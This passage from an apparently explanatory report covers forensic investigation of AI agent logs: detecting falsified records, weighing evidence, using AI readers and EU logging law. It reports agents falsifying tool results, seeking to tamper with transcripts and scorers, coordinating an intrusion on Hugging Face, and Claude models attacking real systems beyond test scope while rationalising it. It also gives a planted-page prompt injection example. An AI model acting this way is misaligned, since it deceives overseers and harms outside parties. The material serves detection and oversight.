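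Vanini and colleagues also describe a dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart, in which examiners had to establish whether anyone had altered databases. Old backups were particularly useful because they showed the data before any later changes. The examiners recovered these backups and compared them with the current versions to find added, changed or deleted rows. They then looked for records out of sequence and compared times inside the databases with those in the file system, which can expose backdating.

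*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) studied how people tamper with timestamps. Students on a digital forensics course received a Windows 10 virtual machine. Its user had opened an email warning that a term referred to illegal material, then searched for the term and downloaded images. The students had two weeks to make the download appear to come before the warning, which would suggest that the user hadn't known the material was illegal. They had full administrator rights but could work only on the running system.

 

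Seventeen students started a study of timestamp forgery on Windows, and ten finished. They found that changing a timestamp creates new evidence. For example, a forged browser history may contradict the browser's cache, and a tool used to alter both leaves its own traces. Many therefore changed the records and then tried to remove signs of the change. They tended to focus on the records that were easiest to alter, and were limited by what they knew about where Windows stores times. The study was small, covered one scenario, and was not designed to measure how often an examiner would catch the forgery.

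An inconsistency in a log doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it. A date of 1 January 1970, for example, could come from a forger or from a program that never set the time.

### Ranking sources by resistance to tampering

When two records disagree, an examiner has to decide which to trust. The C-Scale, which forensic examiners use to express the strength of evidence, gives more weight to a conclusion when several independent sources agree, and more again when those sources are hard to tamper with. Vanini and colleagues propose seven factors for judging that difficulty:

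- whether the user can see the source
- whether the user has permission to change it
- whether the computer has software that can edit it
- whether there are signs that somebody accessed it
- whether it is encrypted
- its file format
- how its contents are organised

For example, Windows comes with an editor for its registry, a database of settings, but its event log viewer can only read or clear logs. Changing a single event would take other software, and installing it could leave traces. The scores are meant for ordinary users, not highly skilled attackers. They probably also overrate some sources when AI agents are involved, since an agent that can write and run its own programs doesn't need to find an editor on the machine. For agents, write access to the source is likely to matter most.

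### Records the agent could not write

Agents had falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts that METR's investigators reviewed in the July 2026 inquiry. Sealing such a transcript with a hash chain would only preserve the false result. To detect the falsification, an investigator has to compare the transcript with records that the agent could not write to.

Dai and colleagues tested a comparison similar to the one Vispute and Kadam proposed for tool calls. They recorded the scaffold's calls to the model and its actions on the computer in a ledger kept outside the scaffold. A program then looked for anything that appeared in only the ledger or only the scaffold's log.

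In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules before producing the logs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It also found real gaps in 15 of those 84, all from the SWE-agent scaffold, which sometimes rejects a model's reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In an earlier round, panels of three readers without the ledger did much worse, flagging 37% of altered logs and 10% of unaltered ones.

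The researchers then tried to defeat their own method by giving an AI model the rules and having it attempt 100 fabrications. The original check caught all 65 that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log. A one-line repair caught every attempt in the second round, but it also raised two false alarms on 21 unaltered logs from one scaffold. In another test, the model and the log both received the same false test result, so the record of model traffic matched the log. The operating system's record of whether the test had failed revealed the false result in all 11 runs that contained one.

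The ledger needs at least roughly as much storage as the logs it checks, and it is only as trustworthy as the person who runs it. To check their own record-keeping, the researchers compared the ledger with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the strictest test, and the two matched exactly. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method's performance on runs of several days is unknown.

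In the July case, Hugging Face had the most useful outside records. Its full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, came out in late July, and Willison (2026) called it "extremely detailed". If a transcript shows a command reaching one of Hugging Face's servers, the timeline may record its arrival. An intrusion step in the timeline with no matching transcript suggests that a transcript is missing or false. A clock error or a gap in either record could also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch justifies further checking but does not prove falsification.

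Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so agreement between the timeline and OpenAI's own account is weaker evidence than it would be if the two companies had worked separately. Hugging Face's first disclosure doesn't have this problem, since it appeared on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved. Agents ran code on some of Hugging Face's servers, so logs from those machines need checking against other logs. Hugging Face could record only what reached its systems, so to check a tool result from inside an agent's own container, investigators would need an outside record of that container.

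### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

Agent logs often contain personal data, which the operator may have a duty to delete. Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so designers usually store the content separately and put only its hash in the log:

```
in the chain       record 2, 09:01, email allowed, content hash 3be9
stored separately  the text of the email
```

The operator can then delete the email, and the chain still verifies because it never contained the text. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, works this way. It encrypts the content, clears it after a set period, and adds a record of the deletion to the chain, so an auditor can tell a planned deletion from a suspicious gap.

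Another method is to encrypt the content and destroy the key, which also makes any backup copies unreadable. The operator has to destroy every other key that could recreate it, too. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a key for each batch of records generates the keys for individual records, so a record can still be decrypted if only its own key is deleted. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, since compliance depends partly on whether the remaining information can still be linked to a person.

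A hash can reveal short or predictable content even after the content is deleted. Someone who suspects that a deleted field held a phone number can hash every possible number and look for a match. Operators can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the content. This doesn't protect names and account numbers in the chain itself, so they should go in the separate store too.

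Crosby and Wallach offer a way to delete whole events from a Merkle tree under a rule agreed in advance, such as a maximum age. The logger can then prove that it deleted only events the rule covered.

All these methods destroy evidence as well as personal data. If another party kept a copy of a deleted email, an investigator can use the hash to check whether the copy is genuine. If no copy survives, the log shows only that the agent's system recorded an email at 09:01 and allowed it.

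## Drawing conclusions from imperfect records

Some errors will remain even after investigators have traced, decoded, dated and checked their records. Investigators can often predict from the type of error what type of false finding it will produce.

| Error in the log | False finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credential or reused name | Wrong actor | Two agents use one API key and look like a single agent |
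| Model name that the provider has pointed at a new version | Wrong actor | The reader blames the old model for the new one's behaviour |
| Clock offset, or ingestion time read as event time | Wrong order | A reply seems to come before its request |
| Duplicated or split records | Wrong count | One upload in 300 pieces becomes 300 uploads |
| Sampling, or a selective export | Wrong count | A log that keeps every failure makes failure look common |
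| Missing input | Wrong cause | An agent seems to act unprompted because nobody kept the web page it had read |
| Agent's explanation read as fact | Wrong cause | A reckless act passes for an honest mistake |
| Renamed or truncated field | False all-clear | A filter stops matching, and alerts fall to zero |
| Falsified tool result | False all-clear | A harmless-looking output hides what the command did |

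Wrongly concluding that nothing happened is usually the hardest error to correct, because it gives nobody a reason to look again, whereas people object when they are wrongly accused.

### Testing a finding before reporting it

Breitinger and colleagues describe event reconstruction as partly a matter of testing hypotheses, in which investigators consider several accounts and discard those that conflict with the evidence. They also count finding gaps and inconsistencies as part of the job, even when nobody can fill or correct them. For logs, a workable procedure is:

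1. Write down the rival explanations, including an innocent one and one in which a record is wrong.
2. For each explanation, list the records that should exist if it is true, preferably before searching for them.
3. Rebuild the timeline with each clock moved as far as its possible error allows, in whichever direction hurts the finding most.
4. Rebuild it again without the doubtful records. Remove one source at a time, then remove together any sources that share a weakness, such as everything the agent could edit.
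5. Report what holds in every version, and state what would be needed to settle the rest.

Suppose an agent's machine sends a customer file to an outside server. At about the same time, the agent fetches a web page containing planted instructions for agents to send files to that server. Dana, who set the agent's task, notices the traffic and revokes the agent's access.

| Record | Logged time | Possible clock error |
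|---|---|---|
| Proxy: agent fetches the page | 10:04:12 | 3 seconds either way |
| Agent's log: upload command starts | 10:04:14 | 2 seconds either way |
| Outside server: file arrives | 10:04:16 | 2 seconds either way |
| Access server: Dana revokes access | 10:04:31 | 1 second either way |

The investigator's two draft findings are that the upload began before Dana revoked access and that the planted page caused the upload.

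The finding about access still holds. According to the agent's log, the upload started no later than 10:04:16, and Dana acted no earlier than 10:04:30. If the investigator excludes the agent's log as unreliable, the outside server still shows that the file arrived by 10:04:18, at least 12 seconds before Dana acted.

The records don't establish that the planted text on the page caused the upload. The agent could have fetched the page as late as 10:04:15 and started the upload as early as 10:04:12, so it may have read the text only after it began sending the file. The upload could also have had other causes.

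| Explanation | Records to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| The planted page caused the upload | The page's text in the model's input, above its request for the upload |
| Dana's task called for it | The server's address in Dana's instructions or in a file that came with them |
| Another program sent the file | An upload with no matching tool call |

The upload command in the agent's log is evidence that the agent, rather than another program, sent the file, though the evidence is weaker if the agent could have falsified that log. The investigator needs the transcript to determine whether the page or the task led the agent to send it. If nobody kept the transcript, the report should say that the upload began at least 12 seconds before Dana revoked access, and that the records don't show why the agent sent the file. If the transcript is found and the page's text appears above the upload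 request, the agent read the page first, even if the timestamps give a different order. The page would then be a possible cause, but the investigator would still have to check Dana's instructions.

A test of clock errors should shift all the records from one clock together. If the proxy and the agent's log had used the same clock, a constant error would have shifted both times equally, and the page would have come first in every version. Testing only the most likely clock errors is also a mistake, because the finding has to hold at the limits. For a long timeline, a program can try thousands of combinations of clock errors and calculate the percentage in which the finding holds. That percentage is the probability that the finding is true only if the program chose errors in proportion to how likely they were.

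If a search finds no bad behaviour, repeating it with some records removed is a poor test of that finding, because a search of fewer records will naturally find less. The investigator should instead ask what the missing records could contain, and combine the answer with the upper limit that the original search puts on the rate of bad behaviour.

Sometimes it is right to report a broader category. METR found that its classifier was very unreliable at telling messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer directly, so it merged the two in its charts. It also reported that a large fraction of the July agents had stopped at the same time, around the start of 12 July, and that it didn't know why. METR's records did not establish that somebody at OpenAI had intervened, though a reader might assume so.

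### Expressing confidence

Readers also want to know how sure the investigator is. In *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (2002), the forensic researcher Eoghan Casey proposed a seven-level scale of certainty called the C-Scale.

| Level | State of the evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Incorrect |
| C1 | Highly questionable | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | One source, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
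| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too little evidence or unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamperproof and beyond question | Certain |

In the example, the agent's log and the outside server independently support the finding about access, so that finding would rate about C4. The finding about the page would rate C3 at best.

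The C-Scale is quick to use and makes examiners ask whether their sources are independent. However, it largely measures resistance to tampering, and most errors in logs have other causes. In the Read case, the dispute over the 2:27 a.m. timestamp was about what it meant, and stronger protection against tampering would have preserved the same misleading time. The scale's wording can also mislead, because "probable" sounds like a statement about what happened, when the examiner has graded the records without comparing explanations.

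Forensic science has since moved towards statements that make this comparison. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends the likelihood ratio:

```
                     chance of this evidence if explanation A is true
likelihood ratio  =  ------------------------------------------------
                     chance of this evidence if explanation B is true
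```

Suppose the investigator recovers part of the agent's upload command and finds an unusual folder name that also appears in the planted text. The investigator judges that this match had a 90% chance of occurring if the page caused the upload and a 1% chance if Dana's task did. The ratio of these probabilities is 90, which counts as "moderate support" for the page as the cause on the guideline's verbal scale.

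If the task had seemed ten times as likely as the page to be the cause before the match, the odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of the page, not 90 to 1. Confusing these two figures is a well-known error in criminal trials, and it can make weak evidence sound conclusive.

The 1% is also a guess. If the true figure were 10%, the ratio would be 9 and the task would still be slightly more likely than the page. DNA examiners can draw on population data, but agent software may change before anyone has counted how often such a match occurs. In 2017 Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued that a likelihood ratio reflects the expert's own judgements and that a juror can't simply adopt it. The ratio also covers only the explanations somebody thought to compare. If another program sent the file, a ratio that strongly favours the page over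 the task is useless.

For most incident reports, it seems best to make the comparison in words. Investigators can state which explanation the records better support, which alternative they compared it with, and which assumption would change the answer if it were wrong. Numbers are worth adding where somebody has measured the error, as METR did for its estimated timestamps.

### Using AI to read the logs

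The procedure assumes that somebody has read the records, but they are often too long for people to read. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the July inquiry ran to many millions of tokens. If each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of sub-agents. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

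The analysis agents searched the whole dataset twelve times, each time for a different behaviour. They picked out passages, rated their importance and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators found the reports hard to understand, and the main findings were often not highlighted. In some cases the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis.

The agents made several kinds of error. Besides leaving data out of a draft figure, as described earlier, one agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for anything interesting produced many claims that proved unfounded when checked. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real.

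The results also depended on how the classifier interpreted its instructions. By its count, at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but METR thinks it applied the question narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. A percentage from an AI classifier is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the question.

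A less obvious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, malicious code was submitted to Hugging Face as network diagnostics, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern, because the message board had approved the submission. The board consisted of other agents taking part in the attack. METR worries that, as a result, its picture of the agents is too charitable or exaggerates how impressive and well coordinated they were.

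Searches also missed known cases of falsified tool results. METR thinks this was mostly because the falsification was complex and happened in background processes that were hard for the classifier to follow. Searching specifically for falsification found far more cases than the general search for deception, but investigators can search this way only for behaviours they have thought of.

METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying but weren't confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk but would have required giving that model access to OpenAI's confidential transcripts.

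METR used the agents anyway because an investigation of this size would have been "completely infeasible" without them in the time available. It believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. The shortage of time is a sound reason to use AI readers to find passages, but a weaker reason to accept their summaries, particularly of motives, without reading the passages.

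### How accurate automated review is

Measuring accuracy requires records whose correct answers are known. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and people marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best automated method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step only 14.2%. Another 2025 benchmark, *TRAIL*, used 148 traces in which people had labelled the errors. The best model scored 11% on identifying both the type of error and its location. Models have improved greatly since, so these scores are a poor guide to current accuracy. They do suggest that AI readers identify the responsible agent more reliably than the step where the failure occurred.

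Anthropic tested a newer monitor on the incidents it disclosed in 2026, in which its models attacked real systems during security tests. The monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads transcripts after a run finishes.

| Incident | What the monitor flagged |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | About 1% of actions with the model's reasoning visible; about 50% without it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | About 50% of actions during the attack |
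| Internal research model breaks into an outside system | The incident, but only because the model had noticed the harm and described it |

Without access to the model's reasoning, the monitor would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, in which that reasoning misled it, but missed the one involving the research model, whose actions alone did not trigger a flag. Operators could run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person read the transcripts where the results differ. This would double the cost of running the monitor, but those transcripts are likely to include cases in which the model's explanation matters most.

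These results come from a few known incidents, so they don't give a general miss rate. They also don't measure false alarms, which determine whether anyone can keep up with the flags. Anthropic trusts its AI graders most when they compare two conditions, such as transcripts with and without an edit, because a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient affects both sides. It advises more caution with a rate from a single classifier.

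### How Anthropic revised its account

A model's reasoning can mislead people as well as monitors. Anthropic trusted Claude's statements that the targets were part of the exercise, so on 30 July 2026 it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions).

Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September. It now attributes the behaviour to "biased reasoning", in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of its task. Its account still includes the configuration error that opened the tests to the internet.

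Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result on its own judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. The 79% figure counts against the earlier explanation, which implied that the model could not tell its surroundings were real.

The explanation also implied that better evidence would have changed what the model did. Anthropic ran edited versions of the episode from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went beyond the test's boundaries in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Even when unambiguous evidence stopped the original upload, the model looked for a simulated way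 to upload the package in 22% of runs.

Momentum may have been part of the cause. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

Explaining every case as Claude mistaking reality for a simulation would have been wrong for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. With an added record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still acted against the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without it. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

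The revised account is better supported because it rests on experiments that could have contradicted it, but it still has weaknesses. Small changes in a question's wording changed the models' answers about what they believed, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The edited runs also began partway through transcripts in which the model was already misbehaving, which may have made it more likely to continue.

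Anthropic's findings about what happened have held up better than its findings about why, although they needed corrections too. On 10 September it revised its estimate of how long PyPI took to remove the malicious package from about 90 minutes to less than an hour. It also corrected a statement that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. The model had tried several and got into one.

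An explanation can keep circulating after it has been withdrawn. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the revised assessment and reported the evidence of biased reasoning, but also said that the environment had accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it".

### The Horizon prosecutions

For years, British courts convicted people based on computer records that nobody had properly tested. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible and often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. BBC News gives the example of Jo Hamilton, whom the Post Office falsely prosecuted in 2006 over a £36,000 shortfall at a village branch in Hampshire.

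The records could therefore suggest the wrong cause, by making a software fault look like theft. They could also identify the wrong person. In 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff had been able to insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that some of these could look like the sub-postmaster's own.

Fujitsu kept a separate audit store that should have provided a check. Investigators could request extracts, called ARQ (audit record query) data, but in many cases the Post Office never obtained them. The Court of Appeal treated this as an important failure when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021.

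The extracts could be wrong as well. In 2010 Fujitsu's staff discovered that newer extraction software no longer removed the duplicate when the audit system had stored a transaction twice. A spreadsheet prepared for court could therefore list the same transaction twice. Staff warned in an internal record that duplicates could cast doubt on Fujitsu's spreadsheets in court. A defence expert who had only the spreadsheet would have struggled to tell a duplicate from two genuine transactions of the same amount.

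English law made these faults harder to expose. The UK Government's call for evidence *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working properly. If a defendant shows that it may not have been, the side relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

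A defendant usually needs the system's error reports and audit data to raise that doubt, but the prosecution or its supplier holds them. A sub-postmaster could say the figures were wrong but couldn't inspect the software that produced them.

When it announced the call for evidence, the UK Government blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that changing the presumption would not stop people from misleading a court. A duty to demonstrate reliability would not have prevented outright lies, but it would have required the Post Office to produce some evidence about Horizon before relying on it, and given defendants something specific to challenge. A signed statement that the computer was working would not be enough, because its author might not know about the faults.

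Critics want different replacements. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and argues that the presumption rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission. It also cites reports that the courts service covered up a fault in its software that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten. Probable Futures, an academic project, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated because criminal cases now use AI systems whose outputs are probabilistic.

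The government's proposed reform would cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. The government counts reports extracted from mobile phones as recorded evidence. The Read case, although American, shows the weakness of that distinction, because the misleading label came from the extraction software. Agent logs would also be hard to classify. An AI reader's verdict on a transcript is clearly software-generated, but the transcript itself combines recorded commands with text that a model wrote.

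The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, with a promise to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". The presumption was still in force when Solicitors Journal called for reform later that year.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry is also taking longer than expected. Its hearings ended in December 2024 (Pilgrim, 2025, *End of year newsletter*). The inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), explained in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the first volume, published on 8 July 2025, gave priority to the human suffering and included an assessment of compensation. The inquiry plans to publish the remaining volumes together. Before Williams's update of July 2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible publication date and described even that as unlikely. It also reported that the police were waiting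 for the final report before recommending any charges.

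## What AI laws and AI logging standards require

Most organisations decide for themselves which records to keep, and investigators can use only what was kept. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes logging compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A general office or coding agent would usually fall outside both groups. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face probably would too, since running a hacking benchmark isn't a listed use.

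### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The central duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

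For most systems, Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" but does not specify which fields to log. One provider of a hiring tool might log every score with the model's version and the applicant's full CV, while another logs a single line for each batch of applications, and both could argue that they comply.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking out wanted people in a crowd, is the exception. Its logs must contain at least four items, each of which is only partly specified.

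| Required content | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Start and end date and time of each use | The time of each match; the time zone; the clock's accuracy |
| The reference database | Which version, if the operator adds and removes people |
| The input data that led to a match | Everything that did not match |
| The people who verified the results | What each of them decided, and when |

Suppose police run a camera from 08:00 to 20:00, and it scans 50,000 faces and reports 12 matches. If the whole day counts as one use, the minimum log contains the start and end times, the name of the database, the 12 matched images and the names of the officers involved. An auditor could check whether the 12 matches were right but couldn't tell when each person passed the camera or how many wanted people it missed. Omitting the other 49,988 faces is justified because it protects people who had nothing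 to do with the search, but that reason doesn't apply to the time of a match or the version of the database.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. A log held by a hosting company may fall outside both duties unless a contract gives the provider or the deployer control of it.

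Six months is a short time to keep logs when an incident can go unnoticed. Anthropic's staff discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had been involved in an incident in January, and a log kept for only six months would already have expired.

### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

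Logs are often the only way to establish a causal link, so a provider with poor logs may take longer to become obliged to report immediately. It can't gain much from the delay, because the final reporting deadlines run from when it becomes aware of the incident.

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate after reporting an incident. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission. This helps protect evidence, but only narrowly. The rule is about investigations, so it may not cover ordinary repairs or scheduled log deletion, and Article 73 does not require anyone to copy the logs first. The rule would also have come too late to save the messages that OpenAI erased when it replaced its package server in early July, because it did so before it knew of any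 attack.

### When the duties begin

Article 12 does not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The logging and retention duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The regulation cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

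Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without the logs that Article 12 requires. Software that changes every few weeks will probably lose this exemption sooner, although providers may argue about which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

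Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone, so incident reporting has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, and the exemption for older systems covers nearly the whole Act, so it is hard to see which providers Article 73 binds before December 2027. Any provider it does bind must explain its incidents even though it had no duty to keep logs.

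### Two standards for AI logs

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Before a standard can have this effect, the Commission must check it against the Act and submit it for listing in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Following a standard is voluntary, but many companies will prefer it to proving compliance in some other way.

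Two standards deal with logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1 ("pr" marks a draft). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one fits it to the Act and includes the annex that matches its clauses to legal requirements. This division of work follows the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN, the European standards body, avoid duplicating each other's work.

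ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. Its draft went to a vote in November 2025, and it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), cites "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests the international version is finished or nearly so. But the same page still describes the European version as a final draft, and ISO/IEC's undated listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes the international version as a final draft too.

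The European standard is further behind. prEN 18229-1 went to enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment, on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date on its listing. The listing now gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. If CEN publishes on schedule, the Commission will have about six months to review the standard before the first high-risk duties begin, and companies will need some of that time to build what it requires.

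CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC can save time on AI standards by skipping the final vote if the enquiry is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional, temporary measure. When they do this, they leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a national body could point out a missing requirement in prEN 18229-1 and still see the first version published without it.

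ISO and CEN charge for the full texts of ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1. The free preview of the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 ends partway through the clause on traceability, before the clauses on what to log and how to store it. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarizes those clauses. The preview of prEN 18229-1 ends at the first row of a table of traceability levels.

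### What ISO/IEC 24970 says

Standards use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities. Much of the draft, available through CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), uses "should" or "can".

| Subject | Shall | Should or can |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Timestamps record when the event happened, as accurately and precisely as suits the event; the provider justifies that accuracy in writing | Entries have timestamps, use the ISO 8601-1 format and follow the order of events |
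| Schema | Documentation specifies the log's data structures | Logs are machine-readable |
| Source | No rule in the preview | Each entry identifies the component, system, user or observer that generated it |
| Links between entries | Logging allows related entries to be traced, if risk requires it, the purpose makes it relevant and it is feasible | |
| Integrity | The organisation identifies its needs for integrity and confidentiality | Logging includes checks that data is accurate, complete and untampered |

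The written justification of timestamp accuracy is the most useful of these requirements because it should give an auditor a figure to test, but the provider chooses that figure. If the company in the office-agent example declared that five minutes was accurate enough, an auditor might find it hard to prove otherwise, even though the order of the upload and the web page depended on a few seconds. The draft also defines a timestamp as the time when the event occurred, so if a collector silently substituted the time it received the record, that time would not meet the definition.

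The specification of data structures, which explains what each field should contain, would also help an investigator. But the preview contains no requirement for each record to state which version of the structure it uses. Annex A contains an information model, a sample data structure that providers can adapt but don't have to follow. VDE notes that the standard imposes no fixed schema.

VDE's summary gives more detail about sources than the preview does. The items it says logs must capture include timestamps, component identifiers, error codes, retry attempts, recovery steps and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Neither text mentions the model's version, so a record that identifies its source only as "language model" could satisfy both, even if the provider had replaced that model the day before.

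The draft requires less for completeness. The documentation has to describe how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory, and one clause covers monitoring the logging component itself for anomalies. An operator could comply with the first rule by writing "when memory is full, the oldest records are overwritten." That sentence would help an investigator understand a gap in the log, but nobody could use it to notice the gap.

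The draft's logging triggers also suit some systems better than others. Their headings are software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, model drift (a change in a model's performance over time) and human intervention. An ordinary, successful tool call has no heading of its own, though it may come under communication between the system and its components, which logs can include under the draft. This matters for agents because a harmful action may consist entirely of successful tool calls, none unusual by itself.

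The draft allows a system to log more often during a cyberattack. This is sensible, but any change in sampling distorts counts unless the log records when the change happened.

### What prEN 18229-1 adds

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, sets a more demanding purpose for logs. It defines traceability, for Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs a sufficient account of how the system was working. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Verifying the version requires logs that identify it, so the definition seems to require version information even though the preview has no explicit rule about it.

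Two other definitions could help investigators. The draft's definition of an event includes "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur". A missed heartbeat from a logging program would fit this definition, so providers have a basis for recording gaps as they happen. The draft also adopts a definition of integrity that includes completeness as well as accuracy. If someone removed a day of records from a log, the log would lack integrity even if every remaining record was genuine.

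One retention rule in the preview improves on the Act's six months. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants, that could mean years, because a pattern of discrimination may appear only when someone compares many decisions.

The draft standard's definition of harm covers injury, damage to health and interference with fundamental rights. It includes damage to property or the destruction of critical infrastructure only if that can lead to one of those harms. But the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. A provider that used only the standard's definition to choose which events to log could therefore have to report an incident that its logs were not designed to explain. The draft has other grounds for logging, such as monitoring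 after sale, which may close some of the gap.

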